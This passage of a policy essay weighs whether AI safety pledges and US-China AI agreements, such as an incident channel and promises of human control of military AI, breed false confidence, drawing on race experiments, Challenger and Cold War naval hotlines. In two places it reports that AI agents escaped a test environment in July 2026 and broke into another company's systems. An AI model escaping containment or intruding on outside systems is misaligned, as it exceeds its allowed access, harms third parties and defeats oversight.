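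The argument's three main premises are that a serious failure will happen, that the damage will be worse if AI is more powerful at the time, and that safety measures mean AI will be more powerful when it happens. A fourth is simply that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues don't apply this argument to safety measures in general. Some measures, such as door locks, don't make the danger they guard against more powerful.

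The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because it depends on the damage from a failure growing forever. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of a serious failure each year, and a safety measure halves that chance. Suppose also that the damage from the first failure equals the number of years that have passed. The table shows the expected damage.

| How long the danger lasts, and how damage grows | Without the measure | With the measure |
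|---|---|---|
| Forever, in step with the years | 5 | 10 |
| Ten years, in step with the years | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Ten years, with the square of the years | 18.7 | 19.1 |

If the danger lasts forever, a failure is certain and the measure doubles the expected damage. If the danger ends after ten years, because people have solved the problem or stopped building more powerful systems, the measure gives them a better chance of avoiding failure altogether, so it does net harm only if damage grows steeply.

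Cappelen and colleagues anticipate the reply that safety could improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safeguard relies on fallible people at some point, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. Another reply, which rejects the second premise, is that the damage from a failure can be limited, as a net under the climber would do. Some promises, such as keeping a dangerous model away from the public, are partly promises to limit damage.

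The philosophers' argument is strongest against effective safety measures. A pledge that doesn't change how companies build AI can't postpone a failure by preventing earlier ones. It could still help AI become more powerful by persuading a government not to intervene, but that would be crowding out, which can be explained without their argument.

### What players did in an experimental race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a simple race. In each round, each player chose whether to develop a technology safely, which moved them forward one step, or unsafely, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end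 won 100 points, worth £2.

The winner, but not the loser, could then lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game.

The 338 players made unsafe choices 58 per cent of the time. The share was 64 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but about 56 per cent when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted a difference between the two higher levels but didn't find one. Players who liked risk in a separate gambling task weren't more likely to make unsafe choices.

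Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations, and the strongest was the rival's previous move. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option more than doubled after the rival had chosen it. But some pairs may have been bolder than others throughout. The analysis the researchers had planned in advance allows for this. In it, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third for players who had just played safe, and the effect fell slightly short of statistical significance. The evidence that players who fell behind took more risks is also modest, despite the paper's title.

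The experiment can't show the effect of pledges or of competition, because no player made a pledge and every player had a rival. The payoffs do suggest why a promise might not last. In the 90 per cent version, two players who always played safe could each expect about 59 points, and two who never did could each expect about 7, so both would gain if they promised to play safe and kept their word. But a player who trusted the rival's promise would have a good reason to break their own, because against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move in a nine-round race wins the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent chance of losing it.

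A useful follow-up would let half the pairs exchange promises that nobody enforces. If pledges cause false assurance, those pairs should take more risks than the others. Evidence from many other laboratory games suggests they would take fewer, because people who could gain by letting a partner down cooperate more when they can talk first. But those games usually don't include safeguards that players could overestimate.

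### How past success can mislead a company

A company could take false assurance from its own safety record. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and described a "normalization of deviance", in which people break a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and the violation gradually becomes normal. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe landing made the next launch easier to approve.

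Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are coming to accept departures from safe practice as normal. They blame pressure to release products, misplaced confidence after earlier successes, warnings that don't reach the people in charge, and overseers who grow too close to the companies. In their view, a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. The companies write their own frameworks, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. Similarly, Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed.

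Past success is weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the *Challenger* disaster. If each flight had carried a 12 per cent chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about one time in 20. A series of uneventful AI releases is even weaker evidence, because each new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

It is harder to tell whether AI companies are drifting in this way. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them well. They concede that these cases can't show how often such drift ends in failure, and organisations that drifted without an accident would have left fewer records. AI companies also no longer have a clean record to reassure them, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and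 broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If companies carried on as before after such an incident, confidence from past success would not explain their behaviour well.

### Whether pledges reduce pressure for a law

The best experiments on whether voluntary measures weaken support for laws are about environmental rules. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, support for regulation fell most when every company in an industry took part. The accord doesn't meet that condition, since Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers didn't sign it. But most of the best-known American developers did, and many voters may not notice who is missing.

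In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, 82 per cent of voters said they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI. People who distrust a promise have less reason to stop supporting a law because of it. But a general question about trust doesn't measure how they would react to a signing ceremony at the White House with a president they support. A survey experiment could test whether news of the accord lowers support for a specific bill, such as one requiring a licence to train the most powerful models.

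The earlier pledges don't seem to have prevented legislation, and in some places legislators built on them. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody is sure what counts as a violation. Developers can also use their frameworks to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Critics can reply that these laws require companies to keep promises they largely wrote themselves, and that legislators might otherwise have set stricter standards.

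The accord may be taking the place of a federal law. Basu describes it as the government's response to an alarming series of safety failures, and the public is easiest to lull into a false sense of security after a scare. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". According to its text, the promises might later become law. But Trump vowed on the day of the signing not to "stifle" the technology, so a strict federal law was unlikely even without the accord, which may therefore not have displaced one.

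### Pledges or competition

AI companies' leaders often don't sound reassured in public, which is some evidence against the idea that safety pledges make their companies reckless. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A prospectus has to list risks for legal reasons, and executives may be more confident in private, but these statements still suggest that they don't think a pledge has made them safe.

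Staff have also warned that commercial pressure was overriding safety. When Jan Leike resigned as one of the leaders of OpenAI's safety research in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives might ignore a warning because they trust their safeguards too much or because they don't want to fall behind, and outsiders couldn't tell which. But staff have mostly complained about priorities rather than overconfidence in safeguards.

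Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had weakened the commitments in their safety frameworks without a clear explanation, and that several judge risk relative to what their competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security requirements so that it no longer covered some insider threats, about a week before it released the first model the requirement applied to.

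These changes suggest that the pledges had restrained the companies at least a little, since a company has no need to weaken a promise that doesn't restrict it. OpenAI's clause also openly makes its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Both points fit an explanation based on competition much better than one based on false assurance. However, a company that weakens its framework usually keeps the name, and few outsiders read the new version. The public may then trust the framework as much as before, even though it protects them less.

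Thresholds could also encourage risk, because a framework that names the abilities a company considers too dangerous implies that anything short of them is acceptable. A manager who wants to release a model can point out that it is below the threshold, and a worried engineer then has to argue against the company's own policy. This would resemble legitimised brinkmanship, but without the framework the manager might have faced no threshold at all.

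Comparing companies could eventually separate the effects of pledges from the effects of competition. If the accord emboldens its signatories, they should start testing new models less thoroughly than Microsoft and Amazon do, even though they all face similar competitors. But each company chose whether to sign, and those with the most powerful models had the most to gain from looking responsible. A fairer test would be to track the same company before and after it signed, and see whether it cut its testing when it made the promise or when a competitor released a better model.

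## Crisis hotlines and AI agreements between the United States and China

Chinese officials argue that safeguards encourage the United States to take risks. For three decades, American governments have asked for hotlines and other ways to reach Chinese commanders in an emergency. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, report that Chinese leaders see these channels as seat belts for speeding drivers. American ships and aircraft regularly operate near China, and the Chinese government wants them to leave. In its view, a hotline might encourage them to come closer or more often by making an accident less dangerous. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Joe Biden's White House, has described the Chinese position in similar terms.

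The same objection could apply to AI. In 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and their leaders discussed keeping humans in charge of military AI.

### Insurance and legitimacy

The comparison with seat belts contains two claims. One is that a hotline, like insurance, encourages the Americans to risk a clash by making it less dangerous for them. That would be risk compensation. The other is that rules for how American forces should behave near China imply that they may be there at all. That would be legitimised brinkmanship.

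*US actions pushing 'guardrails' off track* (Zhao, 2023) reports that Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, complained in March 2023 that American talk of guardrails meant China "should not respond in words or action when slandered or attacked". If he was right, guardrails would make it less risky to provoke China. Douglas Paal, an American specialist on Asia, told Zhao that China seemed to see guardrails as a way to enable American behaviour it could not accept. Asia Society's *Beijing's rejection of "guardrails" in relations with the United States* adds that China doesn't want to manage incidents in the South China Sea, because it wants the United States out of the area.

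If the insurance claim is true, we would expect American forces to take more risks when they have a working channel than when they don't. The legitimacy claim could be true even if an agreement didn't change their behavior. Evidence for it would be that other governments became more willing to accept American operations after an agreement, or that American officials cited the agreement to defend those operations.

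The legitimacy claim has some merit because the two governments disagree about the law. China says that foreign forces may not spy from the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast, while the United States and most other countries say they may. But American officials can argue their position without China's signature, and negotiators can draft an agreement without settling the dispute. For example, the rules of behaviour that the two defence ministries agreed in 2014 leave each side's policy on military activity in those waters unchanged.

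Some Americans have had the opposite fear. Raul Pedrozo, a retired US Navy lawyer, argued in 2012 against a formal agreement with China on naval incidents. He thought it would raise the Chinese navy's standing and help China restrict American operations.

### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

The US-Soviet agreement that Pedrozo didn't want to copy is also the best test of whether such rules encourage risk-taking. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. Soviet destroyers scraped against the USS *Walker* on two successive days in May 1967, and a year later the crew of a Soviet bomber died when it crashed while flying low near an American carrier.

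In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations and to signal their intentions when ships were close together. It also banned mock attacks in which crews aimed guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

By common estimates, dangerous encounters fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Some of the fall came from the shrinking of the American fleet, from about 930 ships in 1968 to about 530 in 1983. But if encounters had fallen only in proportion, there would still have been about 57 a year. Meanwhile, the Soviet navy was sending far more ships into distant seas, which should have led to more encounters. Better relations can't explain the whole fall either, since relations were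 terrible again by the early 1980s.

If the incidents agreement had made each meeting between the two navies 30 per cent less dangerous, their ships would have had to meet about 43 per cent more often to cancel the benefit. Both navies took some risks after 1972, but these can be explained without the agreement. Soviet crews in the Mediterranean practised attacks on American carriers in October 1973 because of the Arab–Israeli war, and three American carriers exercised near the Soviet Pacific coast in 1983 as part of the Reagan administration's strategy of putting pressure on the Soviet Union at sea.

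Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, and the Americans refused. A fixed distance would have been easier to enforce, but it could also have legitimised brinkmanship by letting a captain sail right up to the limit and claim he was following the rules. Without one, he still had to consider whether he was endangering the other ship.

The agreement set rules for encounters at sea but did not settle where each side's ships could go. In 1988, two American warships entered Soviet waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. The Soviet government had signed the agreement without accepting American operations near its coast.

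The agreement had two advantages that an agreement with China would lack or have only in part. First, the American and Soviet navies both sailed all over the world, so each wanted protection from the other. Chinese ships rarely operate off California, so rules for close encounters mostly protect Americans near China. Hu Bo, a specialist at Peking University whom Freeman and McFarland cite, argues more broadly that the American and Soviet militaries were roughly balanced, whereas China is weaker than the United States and so less free to be open. Second, sailors could see violations for themselves, which will matter for AI.

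### Hotlines that nobody answers

The United States and China signed an agreement on maritime safety in January 1998 and announced a telephone link between their presidents three months later. They added a hotline between their defence ministries in 2008, promised in 2014 to notify each other of major military activities, and added a hotline for cybercrime in 2016. The table shows how communication went in seven crises. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* describes the one in 2009, and Freeman and McFarland describe the other six.

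| Year | Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin refuses Bill Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter collides with an American surveillance plane | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | The phone rings unanswered, and officials talk about 24 hours later |
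| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | Nobody seems to use the defence hotline |
| 2020 | Chinese leaders fear an American attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reassures his Chinese counterpart |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, can't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | An American fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister, Wei Fenghe, refuses Austin's call |

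To use the defence hotline, one side has to ask for a call, and the agreement gives the other at least 48 hours to respond. David Sedney, who negotiated it for the Pentagon, recalled that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings, but that when Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders and then "nothing would happen".

American officials know this record well, which is a problem for the claim that hotlines act as insurance. Campbell complained that hotlines tend to "ring endlessly in empty rooms", and a senior Pentagon official told the Senate much the same after the balloon incident. An officer who expects nobody to answer has no reason to feel protected. Mark Esper, a former defence secretary, was an exception, as he thought he could quickly reach Wei to clear up a misunderstanding. Morris and Marcrum (2022) cite his memoir in *Another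 “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer* and consider such hopes misplaced.

A hotline that people overrate can easily do net harm, because it gives so little protection. Suppose American forces make 100 patrols a year near China, 2 per cent of patrols lead to an incident, and one incident in ten leads to fighting. That means 0.2 fights a year. A hotline could stop half of these fights if Chinese officials always answered, but they answer only one call in five, so it stops a tenth of them and leaves 0.18 a year. About eleven extra patrols would cancel this benefit. If commanders expected every call to succeed and added 25 patrols, there would be 0.225 fights a year.

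There is little sign that hotlines and military talks have emboldened American commanders. After the collision in 2001, when the phone calls had gone badly, the United States resumed its surveillance flights within about five weeks. In August 2022 China suspended most military talks, and they did not properly resume until after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. If the talks had been emboldening the Americans, they should have flown less during the suspension. But a Beijing research group that Hu directs counted roughly 1,000 American reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea each year from 2022 to 2024. These totals don't suggest that American flights depend on a phone line, though they could hide changes in how close the aircraft came.

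The balloon incident doesn't fit the seat-belt argument, because the intruding balloon was Chinese. China's defence ministry said it had refused the call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. That is closer to a complaint about legitimacy, since taking the call might have looked like accepting the US decision to shoot the balloon down. *Fortune* also reports that Chinese leaders see hotlines as a way for Americans to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation.

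Chinese officials may have other reasons for not answering. Generals cannot speak to a foreign government until political leaders have agreed on what to say, which may take days. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick, reassuring phone call would waste. Freeman and McFarland rely mainly on outside experts and patterns of behaviour, so they can't show how much the seat-belt argument matters compared with these reasons. The success in 2020 is suggestive, because Chinese officials welcomed the American explanation when they thought they were in danger themselves.

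If Chinese leaders leave the hotline unanswered to keep Americans cautious, they are trying to withhold insurance. The policy could work only if the Americans responded by operating less near China. They seem not to have done so, and the policy therefore puts both sides in greater danger while giving China little in return.

Things seem to have improved after the two governments restored contact. The Pentagon had counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to October 2023, more than in the previous decade, and it reported a sharp drop after the November meeting. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits the renewed channels with better crisis management and Chinese help against fentanyl, but its report draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, who had an interest in saying the channels worked. The channels may not have caused the drop in interceptions,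 since a thaw in relations could have produced both. The interception figures also describe only Chinese pilots, so they can't show whether Americans became bolder.

### What the two governments have agreed about AI

Biden and Xi reached their countries' first agreement on AI in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The agreement was probably shallow, since the United States had already promised in a 2022 policy review to keep a human involved in such decisions, and China had announced no plan to do otherwise. The statement left both countries free to use AI to detect missile launches or recommend targets, which could influence a leader who still made the final decision.

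Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to begin talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They signed nothing on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

Their meeting in Washington that September produced more. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement confirmed the dialogue and the channel. According to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the statement also said that the two governments would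 sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

Neither government has defined an AI incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear how serious an incident must be before anyone uses the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. But a government might find an incident too embarrassing to report precisely because it affects national security.

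Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had also agreed on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of this from the interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

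Only the broader promise would clearly cover a drone that picks its own target in a skirmish. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but that phrase could describe almost any rule.

The two countries kept competing despite the talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent saw no conflict between competing over AI and agreeing on human control of weapons. He also said American companies needed to stay ahead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

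### Who would feel protected

None of the AI agreements creates moral hazard, because none of them shares losses. The table sets out how the other processes could work.

| Process | Who might be reassured | What could follow | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Commanders and officials who trust the incident channel | They use autonomous systems closer to the other side | New orders or plans that rely on the channel |
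| Lulling | Voters and legislators | They stop pressing for safeguards or paying to monitor the rival's AI | Falling concern and budgets soon after a summit |
| Crowding out | Diplomats and campaigners | They stop asking for verification or firmer limits | Officials who reject a stronger proposal because the channel exists |
| Window-dressing | Other governments | They put less pressure on Washington and Beijing | Praise for the agreement, but no further meetings or definitions |
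| Legitimised brinkmanship | Nobody has to be | Forces use autonomous systems in operations that don't count as "major" | An official who cites the agreement to defend such an operation |
| Displacement | Nobody has to be | AI makes more of the choices that come before a human decision | Systems in which one person approves many AI recommendations at speed |

Risk compensation is most plausible for the incident channel. Suppose an AI agent from an American company accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company's computers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation. But an American official who counted on being able to give one might worry less about letting such agents loose on the internet.

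A government could also use the channel to lie about a deliberate attack. If its hackers were caught inside a foreign network, it could blame a runaway AI. Chinese leaders already suspect that Americans use hotlines to escape the consequences of provocations, and this would give both countries a new way to do so. The lie would work only if the other side couldn't check the explanation, but then the other side probably wouldn't believe a true explanation either. Letting both sides exchange technical evidence would make the channel more useful in a real accident and make it harder to lie.

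The promise of human control is even harder to check. A naval captain could see whether a Soviet ship had aimed its guns at him, but he can't see whether a person or a computer has authorised an approaching drone. A software update could turn a supervised weapon into an autonomous one within minutes. The militaries therefore have little reason to trust the promise, but people who hear only that the two leaders have put humans in charge may still trust it.

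An agreement can't easily make a government less careful if that government has taken few precautions. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and named his justice department as the guardrail. An agreement can't persuade him to drop limits on AI that he never intended to impose. The new chip restrictions also suggest that his government had not relaxed about China, though they came before the Shenzhen meeting and are more about winning the competition than preventing accidents. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators had expected such restrictions despite the talks.

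The American public may be easier to falsely reassure, because the September summit came soon after a scare about AI. An Anthropic researcher had resigned that month in protest over safety, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just warned the UN Security Council about the dangers of AI. A survey experiment could test this by showing some respondents news of the incident channel.

Weak agreements crowd out stronger ones only if the two governments would otherwise have agreed to the stronger ones. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Charlie Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but the leaders might cooperate on AI's worst dangers. If so, the weak agreements displaced at most a few narrow ones, such as a joint ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Losing such a ban would still matter, because it would at least specify what conduct is forbidden.

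Both leaders can gain credit from these agreements. Roytburg observes that Xi's language about human control lets China present itself as the responsible power, and Bessent called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. This is consistent with window-dressing, but governments also boast about agreements they mean to keep, so their behaviour after the publicity fades will be better evidence.

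An agreement could legitimise brinkmanship through the words that limit its promise. If humans must approve "major" operations, a commander can argue that smaller ones don't need approval. A swarm of unarmed drones following a rival's ships might well count as minor, even though a collision could escalate. AI companies' safety thresholds carry a similar risk. But neither government has so far published a text that a commander could cite, and nothing would stop the drones without an agreement either. The wording does harm only if it makes such operations easier to justify than they would be with no agreement.

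Displacement may be the most likely of these outcomes, because it doesn't require anyone to feel safe. A military can keep its promise of human involvement by having an officer approve targets that an AI system has chosen. If the system is usually right and sends hundreds of targets an hour, the officer will probably approve nearly all of them. Even without the pressure of combat, Parasuraman's participants missed most faults in a system that had been consistently reliable.

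### Whether the agreements could make war look safer

The stability–instability paradox suggests the more dangerous possibility that the United States or China might be more willing to start a limited clash, for example over Taiwan or in the South China Sea, if both believed that AI could not turn it into a nuclear war. This would happen only if leaders trusted that fighting would stay below some limit, knew roughly where the limit was, and had a reason to fight below it.

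China and the United States have reasons to fight that are much older than their AI agreements. China claims Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, and the United States arms Taiwan and has a defence treaty with the Philippines. A clash would therefore not be evidence that the agreements had caused it.

The agreements create little of the trust. Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons may prevent a machine from launching one by mistake, but it does nothing to stop a frightened or angry leader from ordering an attack. Suppose, as in the border game described earlier, that a strong challenger attacks only if its leaders think a fight has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of turning nuclear. If they put the chance at 0.25 per cent, they don't attack. The Lima statement could change their decision by lowering their estimate to 0.15 per cent, but only if they believed that automated launch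 had accounted for 40 per cent of the danger and that an unverified sentence had removed that risk. Few leaders are likely to believe either, since neither country had said that it would let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons.

The agreements also set no clear limit, because nobody has defined "minimum guardrails", a "major" operation or an AI incident. A leader therefore couldn't use them to work out how much aggression is safe. The vagueness is still dangerous, because each government could decide that its own drone operation was minor and the other's was major. The resulting clash would come from a misunderstanding about the limit rather than from confidence that it would hold.

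So the agreements of 2024 to 2026 are probably too weak to embolden either government in this way. A stronger agreement, under which inspectors could confirm that neither side had automated its nuclear forces, could come closer to doing so, because leaders would have more reason to trust that a clash would stay limited. But the same inspections would also make accidental nuclear war less likely, so a critic would have to show that any extra clashes the agreement encouraged did more harm than the inspections prevented.

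### Small steps and false comfort

Supporters of the agreements mostly claim very little for them. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level talks and ways to manage crises could keep relations between the two countries stable for longer than friendship between their leaders could. After the May summit, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) judged that the leaders had moved to a more pragmatic approach to AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

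According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Security Council that governments should begin with small agreements everyone can accept, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system. The United States and China have started with an alert channel, which is similar to the last step, and have announced no way to verify anything. This order makes sense if a channel is the only thing both will accept, but a warning is less useful to a government that can't verify it.

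Sceptics raise different objections. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded after the May summit that the competition had not changed and that further meetings would limit risks without resolving the main disputes. This criticises only people who had expected more. Morris and Marcrum make a stronger criticism when they warn of "false hope". They worry more that officials would rely on another hotline and neglect to plan how their own government should respond than that the hotline would make American forces reckless.

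In a crisis with China, the White House, the State Department, the embassy and the regional military command would all have to agree on what to do, and Morris and Marcrum say that nobody has a clear system for this. They want the government to set up a chain of command and rehearse it. The government could do this and have a hotline too, but a hotline could lull officials into neglecting the work if they think a call will settle matters.

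These critics still support talking to China. Morris and Marcrum want military talks about crises to resume, and Freeman and McFarland think negotiations over hotlines are useful for routine contact and for repairing relations after a crisis. They advise expecting less from such efforts, which resembles the remedy that restored support for the carbon tax in the green-nudge experiments. If officials said plainly that China may not answer the AI channel, Americans would have less reason to rely on it, and it would still be just as useful if China did answer.

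Better design could also help. Freeman and McFarland discuss the risk researcher Christian Ruhl's proposal for a text-only hotline. A junior Chinese official could confirm receipt of a message without replying, which might get around the rule that only top leaders can approve an answer. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow also used written messages, to give each side time to read and think. In an AI incident, engineers could also attach technical evidence to a message, such as a record of what the system did.

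The two governments could measure how well the channel works by recording how long each side takes to respond. Test calls won't be enough, because Chinese staff always answered those on the defence hotline. It would be better to start by requiring a message about every AI incident of agreed types, including minor ones. Officials would then have to use the channel often, and each side would learn how far to trust it before a serious emergency.
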